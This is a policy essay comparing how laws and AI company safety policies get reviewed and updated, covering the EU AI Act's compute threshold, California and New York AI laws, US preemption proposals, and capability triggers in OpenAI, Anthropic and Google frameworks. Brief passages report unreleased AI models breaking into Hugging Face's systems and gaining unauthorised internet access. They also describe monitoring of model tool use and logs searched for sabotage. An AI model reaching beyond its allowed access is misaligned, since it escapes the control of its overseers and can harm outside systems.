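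The Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review* (2011) shows that members disagreed about research cloning. The majority recommended leaving the law unchanged but said the lack of progress should affect decisions on new licenses. The licensing body already had to consider whether a project was likely to bring a significant advance that "could not reasonably be achieved by other means". The reviewers could therefore encourage stricter decisions without asking Parliament for a new ban. American researchers obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so the failures up to 2011 would have been a poor reason to restore the full ban.

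Stem cell researchers welcomed the result, according to Dean's *Stem cell review recommends no changes to current legislation* (2011). Among opponents, Australians for Ethical Stem Cell Research called the committee "outrageously stacked" in *Cloning left on Futile Life-Support (Legislative Review)* (2011). The group had some reason to complain, because Skene had been deputy chair of the Lockhart committee and was now reviewing a law based on its advice. But the government had also appointed Kevin McGovern, a Catholic priest who ran a center for health ethics, along with a vaccine researcher and a midwife who had written on ethics.

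### Why the reviews led in opposite directions

Part of the difference comes from where each law started. The Montreal Protocol began with a plan to halve CFC consumption, which left plenty of room to tighten. Australia began with a complete ban on cloning, so reviewers could only keep or loosen it. For this reason alone, neither case shows that expert review generally makes laws stricter or more lenient.

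Substitutes mattered a great deal for ozone. Members could end CFC use quickly once companies had other chemicals to sell, but they granted large exemptions for methyl bromide because farmers had no good replacement. Substitutes explain less about cloning. Parliament loosened the law before scientists had developed the new adult-derived cells, and the Heerey majority kept the looser rules afterward.

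Scientists could also measure the harm to the ozone layer. Title VI required American science agencies to estimate when the chlorine in the lower atmosphere would fall back to two parts per billion. Treaty members could compare schedules by how much sooner each would reach that level. But measurement cannot settle the main objection to research cloning, which was that it is wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it.

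Australian reviewers could examine the possible medical benefits, but the evidence for them was unreliable. In 2004 and 2005, South Korean scientists published claims that they had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. These claims turned out to be fraudulent around the time the Lockhart review reported. Parliament knew this when it voted a year later, so supporters argued mostly from what the research might achieve.

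The treaty's members also agreed on their ultimate objective, which the preamble gives as the "elimination" of the chemicals' emissions, so later meetings mainly had to settle how fast to go. Australians disagreed about whether an early embryo deserves the same protection as a person, but they agreed about cloning to produce a child. None of the 264 submissions to the Heerey committee supported it, and both Australian reviews left that part of the ban in place. The same reviewers examined both kinds of cloning, so this contrast within one country is good evidence that agreement on aims matters.

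The choice of reviewers probably mattered less. The treaty's members chose their expert panels together, and the Australian minister needed every state and territory to agree to the appointments for the second review, so nobody with an obvious stake in the result could choose the reviewers alone. Still, the Senate vote in 2006 was so close that a divided Lockhart committee might have changed the outcome. Medical scientists held half the seats on that committee, which was unanimous, unlike the more varied committee of 2011.

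The reviewers' instructions may also have influenced what they noticed. The second Australian committee had to analyze any research that the laws had prevented, which drew attention to the ban's drawbacks. It also had to consider "community standards", so supporters of the ban could present their case too. A legislature that asks only about the drawbacks of a restriction, or only about the dangers of lifting it, can expect a one-sided report.

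### When governments neglect a review

Lawmakers can ignore a review because nothing expires if they do. This matters for AI too, since both the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI require reviews. Australia's second cloning review was late. According to the NHMRC, the national medical research council, it was due three years after the amendments took effect, or around June 2010. The Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2010) records that Senator Guy Barnett was still asking in October whether the government had made any progress on setting it up. The minister named the reviewers on December 21, about six months after the due date.

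In another example from Title VI, Congress required the EPA to report at least every three years on the production and use of the most harmful ozone-depleting chemicals. A general law on reports to Congress ended that duty in May 2000. The limits on the chemicals stayed in force, but Congress no longer required the information that would help it judge them.

Neither lapse did much visible harm. Australian researchers still needed licenses while they waited for the review, and cloning to produce a child remained a crime. An expiry date can force a decision, as it did with the surveillance powers in 2015. But if the cloning law had expired in June 2010, Australia could have lost a national ban that almost everyone supported while ministers were still choosing a committee.

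A scheduled review may also come at the wrong time for a particular question. In 2011 the Heerey majority recommended no change to the rules on embryos with DNA from more than two people. Those rules prevented mitochondrial donation, a technique that helps women avoid passing on certain severe diseases. The technique was still illegal when the Parliament of Australia's *Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve’s Law) Bill 2021* (2021) examined a proposal to allow it. Parliament legalized it in 2022, after a separate Senate inquiry and without waiting for another scheduled review. Until then, families who wanted the treatment depended on Parliament choosing to take up the issue.

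The ozone reviews were harder to ignore because members met every year and could change the limits as soon as they had the experts' findings. The Lockhart report had to go to both houses of Parliament, but nothing required them to vote on it, and Howard's cabinet nearly stopped the process there. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a vote on the reviewers' main recommendations within, for example, six months of their report. The ban would not expire automatically.

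## AI laws: compute thresholds, review clauses and time-limited preemption

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, resembles the Montreal Protocol in having scheduled reviews and no expiry date. It also delegates power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change some details without a new law. California's and New York's AI laws also include provisions for updating them. In Congress, the debate over time limits is mainly about preemption, the displacement of state laws by a national one.

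The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Legislators added those rules partway through drafting, after ChatGPT and similar systems did not fit their plan to regulate AI according to its use.

### A threshold the Commission can change

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A compute threshold like this is an automatic trigger because the presumption applies without an official's decision.

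Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25. With 10,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training takes about a month.

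A company whose model has systemic risk must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

The act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. *Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts chosen by the member countries first. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can then block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. American drafters could not copy this arrangement because of *INS v. Chadha*.

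The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the separate term of the Commission's delegated power. The term runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and is extended for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but changes the Commission has already made would stay in force.

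This resembles a sunset clause, except that the power continues if legislators are too busy or deadlocked to act, whereas the American surveillance powers lapsed that way in 2020. The Commission must report on the power nine months before each term ends, which gives legislators an occasion to reconsider it.

### Why training compute is a weakening measure

The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 27, 2026, despite at least a year of pressure to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis,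 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

The threshold covers models that were remarkable in 2023 and are ordinary now, and it can miss strong models that took less compute to train. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models were probably above the threshold already, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the most advanced abilities with less compute.

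If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a company in 2028 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 6 × 10^23, far below the threshold. Training compute also leaves out much of what now makes models capable. A company can let a finished model work longer on each answer, or train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

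No single threshold can correct both mistakes, because raising it would exempt the ordinary models, as France and Germany wanted, but would also exempt more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would do the reverse. The Commission can add tests of ability or designate models individually, and the official favored using such tests alongside the threshold.

Compute is still a practical threshold because a company can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against records of chips and running time. A model's abilities become clear only after training, and people disagree about how to test them. Compute therefore works better for choosing which models to examine than for measuring danger. Several AI companies tie their own safety policies to measured abilities instead.

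### Is updating optional, and does it run one way?

Article 112 of the act sets out its reviews. The table gives the main ones from the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| What the Commission must review | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The lists of banned and high-risk uses | Within a year of August 2024 | Every year while the delegated power lasts |
| New areas of high-risk use, transparency rules, supervision | August 2, 2028 | Every four years |
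| The powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | August 2, 2028 | No |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | August 2, 2028 | Every three years |
| The act as a whole | August 2, 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | August 2, 2031 | No |

The compute threshold will probably become outdated faster than any other part of the act, but it has no review date of its own. Its first scheduled review is the general report of 2029, unless the Commission decides sooner that a change is necessary.

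*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) compares eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria of adaptability. Schrepel concludes that the laws provide for collecting information but seldom oblige anyone to respond to it. In six of the eight, phrases such as "where appropriate" make revision optional, and in all eight only the Commission can start a revision. He criticizes the AI Act in particular for merely allowing the Commission to propose revisions, and for letting it add high-risk uses but not remove them.

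The text doesn't fully support either criticism. Schrepel writes that under Article 112(10) the Commission "may" propose revisions, but the act says it "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals". His point still mostly holds, since the Commission decides what is necessary and the act specifies no event that would make a proposal necessary. The Commission's control over proposals is also a general feature of EU lawmaking, which the drafters of one act could not have changed.

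The third paragraph of *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission take uses off the high-risk list, so Schrepel is wrong about removal. The conditions are stricter than for additions. To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses there. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. The act therefore makes tightening easier than loosening, whereas the American law on ozone allowed only tightening.

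The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission a new power to limit some high-risk duties for products such as medical devices, where other EU laws already provide equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt rules to do this by August 2, 2027, which is the kind of binding deadline Schrepel found missing.

His broader complaint about slowness is better supported. The Omnibus postponed the part of the act that contains Article 7, so the Commission cannot use that article to update the high-risk list before December 2027. By then, more than three years of the power's first five-year term will have passed.

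The act's largest changes so far have come through ordinary legislation. The Omnibus weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union recalled in the preamble that Article 112 requires regular review of the banned uses, and cited the spread of such systems as its reason for acting. The Commission had left this ban out of its proposal, but the Parliament and the Council added it once the Commission had opened the act for amendment.

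### The trigger that legislators removed

The main purpose of the Omnibus was to delay the duties for high-risk AI. Most were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards, which turn broad duties such as "accuracy" into specific tests. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

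In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties by up to 16 months, so that they would begin only after it confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) explains. The duties would begin six months after that decision for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. If the decision never came, they would still begin on December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second.

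For example, a decision on March 1, 2027, would have brought the hiring rules into effect on September 1. If the decision had come in September 2027, the countdown would have run into 2028, so the rules would have taken effect on the final date in December 2027 instead.

The Parliament and the Council both rejected the trigger and made the final dates fixed, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports that two of the Parliament's committees did so on March 18, 2026, by 101 votes to 9, because they thought the trigger would create unacceptable uncertainty. A Parliament spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that the legislators hoped fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable.

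Their concern was reasonable. A company redesigning a product over two years could have learned the real deadline only six months ahead. The Commission would also have judged whether the standards were good enough while companies pressed it for more time. Some of those companies have experts on the committees that write the standards, so they might have been able to slow the work.

But the legislators also gave up the chance of earlier protection for Europeans who wanted it. The duties would begin by the same final dates under either plan, and only the trigger could have brought them forward. Without the trigger, companies had a date they could plan around.

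Fixed dates are predictable only if legislators keep to them, and these dates replaced one that legislators had just postponed. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Companies that had bet on a delay had saved money that those preparing on time had spent early, and other companies will probably remember this as December 2027 approaches. According to the preamble, the Commission should have its guidance and other support ready in time "to avoid further delays", but the Omnibus sets no consequence if the Commission is late.

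Some effects of the delay will also last well beyond 16 months. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Under the Omnibus, this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that puts a hiring program on sale in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged and never have to meet the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

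The Omnibus did not change the review dates. The first four-yearly review is due on August 2, 2028, the day the duties for AI in regulated products begin and eight months after the other high-risk duties start. The Commission is supposed to examine the fines that countries have imposed, but there may be hardly any high-risk cases by then. There will be somewhat more evidence for the act's general review a year later.

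Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels only gained time. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, Schrepel responds to a call for a pause by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. Schrepel thinks a pause is no solution unless legislators also build in ways to adjust the law, such as a set number of incidents that would force a revision. Both are right that a delay leaves the duties much as they were, but it does give the standards committees time to finish their work, and the unfinished standards were the immediate problem.

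### Yearly advice in California, rulemaking in New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, and uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The state's Department of Technology must assess these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These criteria favor compute, since few measures of ability meet all three. They also reflect the risk that, with frequent updates, a developer may start training under one definition and finish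 under another.

The department can advise, but only the legislature can change the definitions. Still, the legislature will receive the department's first report within a year of the law taking effect, and the department must cover the threshold, among other subjects.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and must report every year. An office that can issue rules can adjust details faster than one that only gives advice, though it must stay within the limits the legislature sets.

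In 2026 California also passed a law on independent verification of AI systems by outside organizations. Reliable outside checks would make it easier to replace compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do, because lawmakers would not have to depend on developers' accounts of their own models.

### How far AI can move between reviews

Whether a yearly review is frequent enough depends on how fast the technology changes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete successfully half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of task models could complete at this success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months.

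If that continued, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over *t* months, or about tenfold in one year (3.3 doublings) and 1,024-fold in three years (ten doublings).

| Period | Where it appears | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Time to object to a Commission change under the AI Act | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | From the Omnibus proposal to its entry into force | About 5 times |
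| 1 year | California's review; EU review of banned and high-risk uses | About 10 times |
| 3 years | EU review of codes of conduct; proposed limit on US preemption | About 1,000 times |
| 4 years | The EU's general reviews | About 10,000 times |

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows tenfold each year, a model that can do one eight-hour day of a person's work would have successors a year later that could complete tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks. After three years the figure would be about 8,000 hours, roughly four years of full-time work, and after four years about 80,000 hours, an entire career.

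The delay is longer than the interval between reviews, because someone has to act on the review. If an important change occurred the day after a yearly review, officials would consider it a year later, and legislators might then take eight months to amend the law, as the EU did with the Omnibus. In those 20 months, task length would have grown 47-fold.

These figures are extrapolations, and the longer-term ones deserve little trust. The same formula gives growth of about ten billion times over ten years, which is implausible, so it should not be used over that long a period. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where progress may be faster than elsewhere.

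Some rules remain useful as AI models become more capable. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model that can work alone for a month as for one that can do so for an hour. Rules tied to a number, such as 10^25 operations, become outdated much sooner. This is a good reason to let an agency change the numbers within months and to use the slower reviews for the law's broader aims. The Commission already has this power over the compute threshold, so its failure to use it by July 2026 was a choice.

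### Ten years, then five, then three

American technology companies have long complained that they may have to follow 50 different state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, both Republicans, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for some laws, such as those on child safety. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

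The proposed preemption of state AI laws failed even after its length was cut from ten years to five. The bill offered hardly any national rules to replace the state laws, so many harms would have had no regulator for the whole period.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft. It would displace for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

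In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. A developer that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. According to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new national standards.

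Safety groups objected even to a three-year preemption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states can now go beyond any national minimum, but the draft would turn that minimum into a maximum and stop them from responding to new harms. The review-interval calculation supports his argument, since AI could change a great deal in three years while Congress did nothing. California's yearly advice on its definitions would also be of little use if the state could not act on it.

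Supporters of a time limit can answer that permanent preemption would be worse for the states, because a minority of senators could block its repeal. With a three-year limit, a minority could instead block renewal, and the states would regain their powers. A limit may also win over lawmakers who would reject permanent preemption.

A lapse, unlike the end of a ban, would leave companies with more rules, because a preempted state law normally stays on the books and can be enforced again. Companies would therefore have reason to lobby for renewal every three years, a problem Kysar warned of with expiring tax breaks. If the national duties outlasted preemption, companies would have to comply with state laws as well.

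Drafters would have to decide whether a state could punish companies afterward for conduct during the three years, which calls for something like a savings clause. They would also have to decide whether states could pass new laws in advance, to take effect on the day preemption ended. If states could not, they would start from laws written before 2026 for a technology that had since changed.

A temporary national law would also produce less evidence than it might seem to. Ginsburg and his colleagues regard temporary laws as experiments, but an experiment needs a comparison. If no state could regulate AI development for three years, Congress would have only its own system to evaluate when the three years ended. Congress could learn more by exempting a few states, but then companies that want a single set of rules would not get it.

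By September the Senate was discussing a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

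The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was not known whether the preemption would expire. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A time limit would matter even more here than in the House draft. If the power to block models expired along with preemption, companies could gain by delaying a risky release until after that date. If only preemption expired, the federal government could still block models, and the states would regain the powers they had lost.

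Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Congress had enacted neither the House draft nor the Senate plan by early December 2026, so the state laws remained in force. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but think it could still lead to a national standard. The new Congress meets in January 2027, when California's first review of its definitions is due and New York's law takes effect.

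## AI company safety policies: capability triggers and exceptions for rivals

Several AI companies wrote safety policies before California required the largest developers to publish one. Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The companies can change these policies without a legislature's approval, so the policies bind them much less than a statute would. But they are the main record of capability triggers in practice. These are rules that start to apply when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability, rather than a compute threshold.

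The policies also overlap with the new laws. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The foundation is still its own Preparedness Framework, which includes practices the law does not require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 12 companies had rules for updating their policies, but only eight had plans for halting development.

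### From a test result to a safeguard

A working capability trigger needs a named ability, a test for it, a safeguard that becomes due, and someone to decide. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has all four. A model reaches the first level for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development, resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from ..."

Google tests its models for such abilities and can also look at how fast its own research is moving. It sets an "alert threshold" below each level to warn staff that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. For the AI research level, Google recommends tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.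 An internal "governance function" must agree before Google releases the model or uses it internally in risky ways. Google can keep developing the model in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels. The company may not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also needs such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" usually make such decisions.

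At all three companies, employees judge whether a trigger has been met, and the safeguards would slow down their employer's business. Reagan had a similar conflict of interest over anti-satellite tests, but outside analysts could observe the Soviet launches themselves, which they can't do with a company's tests of an unreleased model.

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI added an exception for rivals' conduct in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective".

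That last condition limits each reduction in safeguards but not a series of them. Suppose several companies have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 4. The others could drop to 5 and still be more protective. If another rival then released a model at 2, they could drop to 3. The least careful developer would set the standard, much as China could have decided when Clinton's testing moratorium ended. OpenAI's condition on overall risk could prevent this, but only if the company applied it strictly.

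Anthropic originally promised to hold back models that its safeguards could not handle. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) points out that the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Anthropic revised its commitments in February 2026, and Firstpost reported that the company had removed the duty to pause and had cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

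City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* described the new rule as a promise that lapses once a competitor has released a similar system. The text is more complicated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 8, commits the company to delay its most capable models as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and wait until it can, unless it loses its lead.
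- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their safeguards, and wait until it does.

Anthropic's policy does not require it to wait if it has several competitors and one of them is careless. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and it is also when a company has most to lose by stopping alone. A revision in April 2026 added that Anthropic might pause in other cases too, but did not require it to.

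Google considers rivals' models when it judges how much risk a release would add. Under its framework, the added risk "is likely low" if other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. For releases of models that reach its capability levels for AI research, the framework's list of factors does not include rivals' models, though the list is not exhaustive.

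| Company | Rival conduct that matters | Who judges it | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | That it is adjusting its requirements |
| Anthropic | Competitors' abilities and safeguards, including those of models still to come | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the comparison plays a major role | What it knows about competitors and how this affected its decision, with redactions allowed |
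| Google | Similar public models with weaker safeguards | An internal governance function | Nothing specific to the comparison |

Anthropic's disclosure rules are the most demanding. If the company argues that others are already causing a risk, it has to show its comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in choosing the company's directors, which gives the trust some independence from management. Google aims to inform governments only if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards have not reduced. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

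None of these policies requires an outside body to verify the rival's conduct. Outsiders could check OpenAI's condition fairly well, because anyone can test a released model. Anthropic's conditions also depend on models that competitors have not finished, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Congress also named no one to decide whether the condition in its 1992 nuclear test law had been met, but seismologists around the world could detect a full-sized explosion.

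### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

The clearest case of a trigger firing began on August 7, 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's definition of this level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

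Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good answers or actions. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covered. Staff who received the most serious kind of alert were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

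OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool use because of the rating, but the two-week pause had a second cause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had already paused some work because of it. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. On this evidence, incidents slowed the company at least as much as its capability trigger did.

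OpenAI later released Astra models to the public with the Critical rating. Its framework requires safeguards at that level but does not forbid release. In December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access. The institute still thought the result supported the rating.

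The episode also led OpenAI to change its rules. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The training run itself would trigger this duty, so nobody would first have to establish that the model was dangerous. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release.

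### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first is if AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI's own work plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, the company would look for a gain of roughly 81 times (9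 × 9) in a single year.

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

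METR therefore thought that a doubling of this kind had already happened, while Anthropic relied on one it expected. Both can be right, because METR measured tasks with clear instructions, whereas the threshold concerns models' abilities as a whole and compares them with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic's policy applies in either case, since its wording is "observe or expect". Google's wording requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so an expectation would not have been enough. A legislature would also have to choose whether an expected change is sufficient. A trigger based on expectations can start a safeguard in time, but it gives more discretion to whoever makes the forecast.

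Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods that speed up research would add to the danger the threshold addresses, but the public then has to trust either Anthropic or METR.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It would have to delay only in one of the two situations involving competitors, and it could hardly have clear evidence of a safe lead while OpenAI and Google are developing comparable models. If Anthropic heavily redacts its risk reports, it must now let at least one outside reviewer see the missing parts and ask for public comments within 30 days. It also plans, at this level, to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search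 them for sabotage and security problems.

### Moving thresholds

Anthropic had rewritten this threshold several times before meeting it. The table draws on the change log in its policy.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
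| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Revised how to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing |

Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than usual. Under the July wording, this doesn't count. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

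A company that narrows a threshold as its models approach it may never have to act, so such changes invite suspicion. Congress did something similar in 1987, when it raised its deficit targets after they had become unreachable. But Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold only four months after narrowing it, which counts against the suspicion in this case. The declaration was also easier to make because it placed relatively little burden on the company.

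The companies have reasonable arguments for revising their rules. Anthropic found that testing every three months led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so it changed the interval to six months. It dropped its original trigger for models that can copy themselves and operate alone because it decided that this ability, at the level first described, did not require stronger safeguards. It also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, "developers with the weakest protections" will set the pace. Google says some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them.

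A better test is a stronger reason to change a trigger than competition is, because it improves the trigger whatever competitors do. The argument that rivals are less careful can justify any relaxation as long as it is true of one rival, and each company can make it about the others. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, and the company publishes them with a change log, so critics can at least see which commitments it has given up.

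Tests can make a trigger hard to apply even when its wording stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network became little help in comparing the strongest models once two of them had beaten it every time. Researchers call such a test saturated. A company then knows that its model has passed a certain level but not by how much, and it needs a harder test to tell whether the next threshold is near. Google can respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is sensible if the test was too easy, but the staff who move the threshold also decide whether the test was too easy.

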